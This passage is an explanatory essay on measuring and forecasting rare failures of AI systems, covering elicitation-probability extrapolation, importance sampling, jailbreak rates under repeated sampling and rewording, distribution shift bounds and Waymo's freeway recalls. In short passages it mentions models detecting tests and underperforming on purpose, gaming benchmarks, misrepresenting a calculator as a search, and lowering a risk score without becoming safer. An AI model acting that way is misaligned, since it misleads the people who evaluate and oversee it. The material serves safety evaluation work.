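Limited capability is evidence of the stronger kind, and it is often testable. A model that can do a dangerous task will usually succeed fairly often when skilled testers try hard to make it, so a few failed attempts are strong evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur gives an example in which a testing campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a model with the higher risk and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the acceptable model. Shifting the odds that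 much between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. To estimate the 90% figure, testers have to try the campaign on a model known to have the ability. Kaur notes that companies almost never report this figure.

However, evidence from limited capability becomes outdated as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. An owner who relies on what a system cannot do has to recheck every new version. The check is also less reliable if models recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

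Sometimes a design rule can remove the need to show that a failure is rare, as with the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If a small conventional program gives each new version of the invoice agent only 1,000 invoices on its first day, a faulty update cannot break the event limit that day, and the owner only has to verify that the program counts correctly. A corrupted database and a new kind of fraud would each need their own limit.

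Arguments that a failure is merely unlikely are harder to combine. Suppose an owner has three such arguments, based on tests, simulations and a design review, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. But all three could rely on the same mistaken description of how suppliers send invoices. If there is a 2% chance of a shared mistake that undermines all three, the chance that they are all wrong rises to just over 2%, about 20 times as high.

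AI models can have a particular version of this problem. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it believes it is being tested, that strategy shapes all the results, so even together they can reveal only what it allows. Cotra notes that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, in which case good scores on ten benchmarks could all have the same uninformative cause.

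Testing also can't easily show that the arguments are independent. Butler and Finelli made this point about backup programs written by separate teams. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. They could actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, and a test lasting 100 years would still probably show no joint failure.

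There is also a limit on how much a single argument can prove. Say a design review concludes that a disastrous day has a probability of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the review contains a serious error, in which case the probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the review is wrong. A more detailed calculation inside the review would hardly change the result, whereas a second team that starts from different records and assumptions might.

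The same caution applies to the prior in conservative Bayesian inference. If the owner's 90% comes from simulations that leave out the same unusual invoices as the test, the clean test partly repeats the prior evidence, and the method counts the overlap twice. The owner can reduce this risk by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and counting pieces that share a doubtful assumption as one.

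## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record near misses. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly approves forged invoice A in 2% of runs and forged invoice B in one run in a billion. If a tester runs each once, the agent will probably reject both and pass. But the 2% rate is a warning that a million other invoices may include one the agent approves half the time. Testers who measure the probability of failure on each input can use such warnings to estimate failures too rare to appear in their test.

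### A probability for each input

The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the model runs on it once. The term comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at Anthropic. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so this chance can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For an input x,

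p(x) = P(an output for x shows the unwanted behaviour).

Testers can estimate p(x) by running the same input many times. If the failure consists of outputting a particular word, such as "approve", they can often read its probability from the model in a single pass, which takes far less compute. This shortcut fails when the model reasons at length before deciding, because the probability then depends on the reasoning.

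Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk:

| Measure | Formula | What it tells the invoice owner |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | max p(xᵢ) over n inputs | How reliably the agent fails on the worst invoice it will meet |
| Behaviour frequency | P(p(x) > τ) | What share of invoices the agent fails on with a probability above τ |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)) over n inputs | The chance of at least one wrongful payment |

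Aggregate risk is useful for failures that should never happen, such as a payment that empties the company's bank account. It is of little use for ordinary wrongful payments, because the owner accepts 100 a day and the chance of at least one is practically 100%. To check the limit on the average number of wrongful payments, the owner can instead add up p(xᵢ) over a day's invoices, which gives the expected number for that day.

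### The same average, spread thinly or concentrated

The steady agent from earlier fails on every invoice with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Compare it with a brittle agent, which always fails on 1 invoice in 10,000 and never on the rest:

| | Steady agent | Brittle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful payments a day | 100 | 100 |
| Aggregate risk over 1,000 different invoices | 9.5% | 9.5% |
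| Worst-query risk over 1,000,000 invoices | 0.01% | 100% |
| Share of invoices with p above 50% | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected wrongful payments if an invoice it got wrong arrives 5,000 more times | 0.5 | 5,000 |

The owner can tell such agents apart only by running them on the same invoice repeatedly. If a supplier sends the same kind of bill to 5,000 branches, the brittle agent may get all of them wrong, five times as many errors as the owner can recover from in a day.

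Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit a failure. For example, someone who keeps asking for dangerous information may eventually get it, although no one wording works reliably. An owner who looked only for bad invoices would miss this kind of risk.

### Extending a line beyond the test

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query in a large deployment from how quickly the highest failure probabilities rise in a small test. Suppose the invoice owner measures p for 999 randomly chosen invoices. Most values are close to zero, and the ten highest are 2%, 1%, 0.7%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.25%, 0.2%, 0.18% and 0.15%. If the owner had run each of these ten invoices once, there would have been about a 94% chance that all ten passed.

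The first step is to turn each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score keeps the invoices in the same order but has no upper or lower bound, so a straight line through the scores cannot produce a probability above 100%.

The owner then takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. If M invoices were tested, a standard estimate of the share of all invoices that score at least as high as the i-th highest is i/(M + 1). Statisticians call this share the survival, S.

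| Rank | p | Score ψ | Survival S | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −1.36 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 1% | −1.53 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| 5 | 0.4% | −1.71 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| 10 | 0.15% | −1.87 | 0.010 | −4.61 |

Next, the owner fits a straight line to the ten points by least squares:

ln S = aψ + b, with a ≈ −4.57 and b ≈ −13.14.

The last step is to extend the line. The worst of n invoices should have a survival of about 1/n, so its score is about −(ln n + b)/a. For a million invoices, ln n is 13.82 and the score is 0.15. Reversing the transformation gives

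p = exp(−exp(−0.15)) ≈ 42%.

| Invoices | Forecast for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 42% |

The same line gives the other measures. It implies that the agent fails more than half the time on about 1 invoice in 2.7 million, or about one every three days. Adding up the probabilities along the line shows that the riskiest 1% of invoices would produce about 95 wrongful payments a day, nearly the owner's whole allowance.

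For the event limit, the owner should apply the method to whatever recurs, such as layouts. If the ten probabilities above had come from 999 layouts of large suppliers, extending the line would give a failure rate above 20% for about 1 layout in 58,000. At 20%, a layout with 5,000 invoices a day breaks the limit. A company that takes on 50 such suppliers a year would encounter a layout above that rate about once every 1,200 years.

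The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the survival is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set the location and spread. For large ψ this is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line. Theory alone does not guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues motivate that choice by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training, and then rely on experiments to support it.

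### How accurate the first forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to answer with a particular harmful sentence. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve and so relies on typical queries as much as extreme ones.

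| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in worst-query risk, orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error in aggregate risk (1,000 test queries), orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those outside the range missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these misses were probably between one tiny probability and another. An invoice owner would hardly care about such a miss if, for example, the worst invoice failed once in a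 trillion runs instead of once in a billion.

The forecasts did better on behaviours that were less rare. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key ingredient or step. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no test query produced that content more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast exceeded 50% in three cases out of four. They also gave a model about 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.06, though answers to such questions may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

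These results are a reasonable starting point, but they cover only a modest extrapolation. The largest deployment in the worst-query tests had 90,000 queries, as many as the invoice agent processes in about two hours. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same generator, so the test queries were as representative of deployment as they could be.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer runs

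Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs for a single input, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and correct the estimate for the alteration.

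The correction gives each failure a weight equal to how likely the original model was to produce that output, divided by how likely the copy was:

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ [P_original(output) / P_copy(output)] × h(output),

where k is the number of runs and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose an altered invoice agent makes 100 wrongful payments in 500 runs, and each of those outputs is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Each failure then counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 5,000. In 500 runs of the original agent, the owner would probably have seen no failures at all.

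Angell and colleagues make the copy by adjusting the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They search for a version that stays close to the original, because a copy that fails in very different ways produces erratic estimates. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an owner who rents a model would have to ask the vendor to run it. An estimate can also be much too low if the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that occurs in the original.

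Other papers use different methods. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gradually steers sampling toward unusual outputs, although its experiments mostly concern the readability of short stories. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activations and suggests using the resulting probabilities in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

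### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' training, to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they first generated an answer by choosing the most likely next word at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

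| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | With at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% in the second column is the share of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful answer was high enough to produce at least one in 10,000 tries, not the share of its answers that are harmful.

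A second model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. A judge that flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge used here is more accurate than that. If its false-alarm rate is the same for every model, false alarms can account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. An owner measuring very small probabilities should still have a person check a good share of the flagged outputs.

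### Small changes in wording

Elicitation probabilities also vary sharply between inputs that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The probability of a harmful answer often moved by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, these were the estimates for the original and for the worst of its 25 rewordings:

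| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 8,000,000 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording a request, but the effect also appeared in ordinary sampling. With 100 samples for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%.

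An invoice agent that rejects a forged invoice 10,000 times in a row might therefore approve it one time in five if "consulting" replaces "advisory services" in the description. Measuring p for several variants of each invoice would show whether this happens. It would also show whether the agent makes errors on a supplier's invoices generally or only on those with particular phrases, which affects how many wrongful payments one cause can produce.

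### Ten points determine the line

Forecasts from the ten highest scores are sensitive to luck, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. In the invoice example, the highest probability was 2%. Suppose it had been 1.2% or 5%, with the other nine unchanged:

| Highest p in the test | Forecast for the worst of 1,000,000 | Invoices with p above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 32% | 1 in 14 million |
| 2% | 42% | 1 in 2.7 million |
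| 5% | 71% | 1 in 119,000 |

If the original line were exactly right, the top invoice would still be that far ahead of the second by chance in about one test in seven, and that close to it in about one in six. The forecast for the worst invoice changes by a factor of about two, but the frequency changes by a factor of more than 100. An owner who needs a frequency should repeat the calculation on several random samples and report the range. When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts over many evaluation sets, they roughly halved the error in behaviour frequency.

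Using more than ten points reduces the noise but relies on less extreme inputs, which may follow a different line. Testing more inputs also helps, without that drawback. As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the average error in worst-query risk fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

### When the test misses the riskiest inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and moderation software had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where the method did worst for each model, the median ratio of the true worst probability to the forecast ranged from 5 to 246 across models. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder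 to forecast.

This is a harsh test, since 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used for worst-query risk. The test also covers only one kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts from 5,000 prompts were too high on average for four of five other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a reply. For the measure most like the offensive-word one, forecasts were too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000. The direction of the error therefore varies, so an owner cannot correct it with a single fixed adjustment.

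Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. Chance affects which scores come out highest, and with ten points it tends to make the forecast too high. That may be why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The true tail may also bend away from a straight line in either direction. Finally, the deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

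Missing a rare kind of input is the most serious of these errors. Suppose 1 invoice in 100,000 uses a new style of forgery that the agent approves 90% of the time. A sample of 999 invoices has a 99% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary invoices, and the line would still put the worst of a million at 42%. But about ten of these forgeries would arrive every day. The owner would need to test about 300,000 invoices for a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule.

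Extrapolation can therefore show more than pass-or-fail tests only for failures that have near misses among ordinary inputs. This makes a high forecast more informative than a low one. If the line predicts that some invoice will fail 42% of the time, the owner has a good reason to look for it. A low forecast may only mean that the sample did not include the dangerous kind of invoice.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Some earlier attempts had left models replying mostly with asterisks. The largest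 model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so an owner would need a separate measure to check the result.

### Inputs that arrive together

The forecasts also assume that each deployment input is an independent draw from the distribution that the testers sampled. Angell and colleagues make the assumption explicit in their formula for the chance that at least one of n queries has a risk above τ:

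1 − P(p(x) ≤ τ)ⁿ.

Suppose the agent processes a million invoices a day and always fails on 1 in a million. If invoices are independent, at least one such invoice will arrive on 63% of days, and usually only one or two. If invoices instead arrive in batches of 2,000 that are nearly identical, a bad batch will arrive once in 2,000 days, or about every five and a half years. The average is still one wrongful payment a day, but all 2,000 happen at once. Because the formula assumes independence, it overstates how often problems occur and badly understates their size.

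Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 reworded requests, using a random 30% to predict the risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every original request represented in the second group was also represented in the first. The experiment supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The invoice owner could run a harder test by estimating the line from some suppliers and checking it on others.

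The choice of distribution matters even when the draws are independent. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model runs on far too long or keeps repeating itself, without access to its internals. Their method finds the prompts that come closest to the failure, generates variations of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. If one in ten prompts passes each of four successive thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 model runs. But a mathematical rule generates the prompts, and the estimates changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues used a different one. They say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often users will see the failure.

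### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct approach that the company now uses before releases. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. A grading model then counts the failures. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

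The results in the full paper are more mixed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer than the baseline for only 11 of the 20 kinds, but it did better when rates changed more, and was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst prediction was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

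Replaying conversations only counts the failures that occur, so it can't measure the rate of very rare ones. OpenAI says the method can detect failures as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests and deliberate attacks for anything rarer. The invoice owner's limit, an average of 1 wrongful payment in 10,000 invoices, is well within that range. If the owner replays a million past invoices through a new version of the agent, a version at the limit will make about 100 wrongful payments, enough to count directly and sort by cause. Extrapolation is more useful for failures that the replay would probably miss, such as a payment to a criminal's account that happens once in 10 million invoices. Even then, the replayed invoices could supply the near misses to extrapolate from, if the owner records the agent's probability of approving each invoice as well as its decision.

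## Allowing for conditions that differ from the test

Replaying a million past invoices shows how a new version of the agent would have handled last month's work, but next month's may differ. A government may change its tax forms, the company may buy a competitor, or a large supplier may switch to new billing software. A difference between the inputs or conditions in a test and those in use is called a distribution shift.

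### How one change produces many failures

Suppose 1 invoice in 1,000 uses a new tax form, and the agent makes a wrongful payment on 2% of those, or about 20 a day. This is well within the owner's allowance of 100. Then a government makes the form compulsory for suppliers who send 20% of the company's invoices. From that day, 200,000 invoices a day use the form, and the agent makes 4,000 wrongful payments a day on them.

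The agent has not changed; it had the same weakness during the test, but few invoices triggered it. If it made 100 wrongful payments a day before the law, it now makes about 4,000. Because the law took effect for everyone on the same date, the extra failures begin together and exceed the event limit of 1,000 on the first day.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that hardware parts wear out or break at random, while software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does little to uncover design flaws.

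A failure rate still seems meaningful even if the agent always responds to a given invoice the same way, because which invoices arrive is partly random. But the rate describes the agent together with a particular mix of invoices, so anyone who quotes it should say which mix.

### Declaring the operating conditions

The operating conditions are the declared range of inputs and circumstances for which someone claims a failure rate. Engineers of driverless cars call this the operational design domain, which might cover certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. Khlaaf proposes defining such a domain for AI systems in general, because a model usable for almost anything has too many possible risks to evaluate. Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a later test counts for or against a certificate only if it uses the same range of inputs and acceptable failure probability as the certificate.

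The invoice owner might declare that the agent handles invoices of up to $10,000, in English or Spanish, from approved suppliers, while the supplier database is less than a day old. A simple program can check each of these conditions before the agent sees the invoice. A condition that nobody can check is of little use. For example, if the owner limited the claim to honest suppliers, the claim would no longer cover fraud, but the agent would still receive fraudulent invoices.

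Dai and colleagues would let a system act more independently only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible. For the database, the signal could be the time since the last update, the action could be to stop approving payments, and the person could be the database manager.

The owner should also report how much of the real work falls within the declared conditions. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for 60% of invoices is a much weaker claim than the same rate for 99% of them.

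### A tolerable rate for each case

Within the operating conditions, some invoices are harder than others. The owner can divide them into cases, set a tolerable rate for each, and weight the rates by expected use:

| Case | Share of invoices | Tolerable rate | Wrongful payments allowed a day | Clean test invoices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, familiar layout | 90% | 1 in 20,000 | 45 | 59,914 |
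| Known supplier, new layout | 8% | 1 in 2,500 | 32 | 7,488 |
| New supplier | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2,995 |
| Total | 100% | | 97 | 70,397 |

The last column uses the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence and assumes independent invoices, so clustering would raise its figures. Each of the three tests has a 5% risk of passing an agent that is at the limit for that case. The risk that at least one test does so could be as high as 15%, and keeping that combined risk to 5% takes about 37% more invoices.

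A random sample of 70,397 invoices would contain only about 1,400 from new suppliers, less than half the number needed. The owner therefore has to include more rare cases in the test than a random sample would, then weight the results by each type's real share of the work.

If the mix changes, the owner can recalculate the average without a new test. For example, if the company buys a competitor, new suppliers might go from 2% of invoices to 20% while familiar layouts fall to 72%. The allowed wrongful payments would then become 36 + 32 + 200, or 268 a day. Every case would still be within its own limit, but the average could be 2.7 times what the owner accepts.

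### Conditions that nobody tested

A test supports no failure rate for a condition it did not include. If untested invoices make up a share u of the work, and the agent fails on the rest at a rate of at most p, the most anyone can say from the test alone is that the overall rate is no higher than

(1 − u)p + u.

This counts every untested invoice as a failure. The table already accounts for 97 of the 100 wrongful payments the owner accepts, so on this basis the agent could handle only 3 untested invoices a day.

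Suppose 500 handwritten invoices arrive each day and the test included none. The owner can exclude them from the operating conditions and send them to staff, but the program that sorts them has to be accurate. If it misses 1%, 5 a day still reach the agent.

Sometimes the owner can argue that an untested condition makes no difference. If ordinary software converts every currency to dollars before the agent sees the invoice, a new currency should not affect the agent. In the claim, the owner should present this as an argument about the design, since no test result supports it.

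Small variations on a tested input are an intermediate case. Levy and Perl recommend making many slightly altered copies of an input, recording the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each, and fitting a bell curve to estimate how often the system would choose that answer. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method's estimates were within 1% of exact counts. If that means one percentage point, the estimate could be off by a hundred times the invoice owner's limit.

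The version for whole categories of input adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that does not depend on how rare failures are. A margin of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would require about 150 million inputs, compared with about 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. The bell curve does not always fit either, and Levy and Perl give language models with random typing errors as an example. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change how often a language model fails, so it may not be safe to treat an input as tested because it looks almost the same as one that was.

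### How far a limited shift can raise the rate

When the inputs in use are the same kinds as in the test but in different proportions, there is a limit to how much the failure rate can rise. For each input x, let w(x) be its share in use divided by its share in the test, and let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails on it. The chi-square divergence measures the size of the shift:

χ² = average of (w − 1)² over the test inputs.

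It is 0 if nothing changes. It is 1 if, for example, half of the invoices in the test are of kinds that never occur in use and the other kinds become twice as common.

The failure rate in the test, p, is the average of f. The rate in use, q, is the average of w × f over the same inputs. Since w averages 1, w − 1 averages 0, and subtracting the constant p from f makes no difference:

q − p = average of (w − 1)f = average of (w − 1)(f − p).

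By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is χ², and the average of (f − p)² is the variance of f, so

q − p ≤ √(χ² × variance of f).

Because f is between 0 and 1, f² is never larger than f. The variance of f is therefore at most p − p², which gives

q ≤ p + √(χ² × p(1 − p)).

With p = 1 in 10,000 and χ² = 1, the square root is about 0.01. The failure rate in use may therefore reach 1.01%, which would mean 10,100 wrongful payments a day instead of 100.

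The brittle agent described earlier can reach this worst case. It always fails on 1 invoice in 10,000 and never on the others. If those invoices become 101 times as common and all others become 1% less common, χ² is 1 and the failure rate is 1.01%. The steady agent fails on every invoice with the same small probability, so the variance of f is zero and changing the proportions of invoices cannot raise its failure rate.

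Another way to limit the shift is to cap how much more common any input can become. If no w is above k, the average of w × f cannot exceed k times the average of f:

q ≤ kp.

In the example where half the invoices double, k is 2 and the agent makes at most 200 wrongful payments a day. This limit is much lower than the one based on χ² because the cap is a stronger assumption. A cap of k implies that χ² is at most k − 1, but a χ² of 1 still allows a rare kind of invoice to become 101 times as common.

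A cap is reasonable when past records show how quickly the mix can change. It is hard to defend when one person, such as a fraudster, can send unlimited copies of an invoice. Neither bound covers inputs that were missing from the test, because their share has grown from zero, which makes w infinite.

### Are worst-case bounds too loose?

An owner could fairly object that a bound of 10,100 wrongful payments a day is useless. To keep the worst case within 1 in 10,000 when χ² is 1, the agent's failure rate in the test would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Showing a rate that low would take 300 million test invoices without a failure, and hardly any agent would qualify.

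The usual reply is to assume more about how the shift happens. The purchase of the competitor can serve as an example, with the agent at its limit in each of the three cases:

| What the owner assumes about the shift | Most wrongful payments in a day |
|---|---|
| Only the shares of the three cases change | 268 |
| No invoice becomes more than 10 times as common | 970 |
| χ² is at most 1.66 | about 12,800 |

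All three assumptions are true of this shift, but the first is the most specific and gives a figure the owner can act on. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the competitor's suppliers may differ from earlier new suppliers, for instance by charging taxes the agent has rarely seen. The owner can allow for some of this difference by also applying a cap within each case. If the riskiest invoices in every case could become twice as common, the figure rises from 268 to 536.

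Measuring failure probabilities on individual invoices can also tighten the bound. If the agent's failure probability is at most 10% on every invoice, the variance of f is at most p(0.1 − p), and the bound falls from 1.01% to about 0.33%. But a sample can't establish that no invoice has a failure probability above 10%.

An owner who calculates χ² from the shares of a few broad cases will tend to underestimate it, because those shares do not reflect changes within each case.

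Dai and colleagues recommend testing a system against the worst distribution within a chosen set around normal conditions. Choosing that set requires most of the judgment. It seems best to limit the failure rate separately for each type of case, with some allowance for change within each type, and to use the chi-square bound as a warning about how much a very low measured failure rate depends on the mix of inputs.

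### Waymo and the closed freeways

In 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo had a very good average record and a cluster of failures that its regulator would not tolerate. By Waymo's figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June and had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. The reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study found a smaller difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for humans.

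Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25.

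The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the later counts:

| Date in 2026 | Incidents |
|---|---|
| April 11, Phoenix | 1 |
| April 19, Phoenix | 5 |
| May 18, Bay Area | 7 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 |
| November 9 | 3 |

In the week of November 9, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to bypass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

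Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On November 20 Waymo announced two recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one over how they handle manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, Rivers reports. Waymo had already corrected the traffic-control fault, in which cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had no lasting fix for the freeway fault, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says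 none of the October and November lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

The 82% figure is consistent with all of this. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeway driving. The crash rate also excludes incidents without a crash, even if the car came close to a construction worker.

The incidents also clustered. From October 1 to November 6, one occurred about every four or five days. If incidents were independent, that rate would produce a day with three or more about once in 700 days, and a day with seven practically never. All the cars ran similar software, so one closure that the software handles badly can cause errors in every car that reaches it.

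Removing freeways from the operating conditions worked quickly because Waymo did not have to find the cause first. The cars could also recognise this boundary, since a map shows where the freeways are. Waymo could not simply tell them to avoid closed lanes, because failing to recognise closed lanes was part of the problem. An invoice owner in the same position should exclude every invoice from the country with the new tax form rather than rely on the agent to spot the form.

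Waymo had already taken a similar approach to flooding. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA (2026). Rivers compares the interim remedy to the freeway restriction. Regulators can also narrow the conditions. Driverless cars must stay out of, or leave, a designated area during a public safety incident under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

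An operator that wants to widen the conditions again needs evidence from the condition that caused the trouble. Waymo's return to freeways in June shows how hard that evidence is to get. To show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than 1 closure in 100, Waymo would need them to handle 299 independent closures without an error. A hundred cars passing the same cones on one night would count as little more than one closure.

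### When the model can tell that it is in a test

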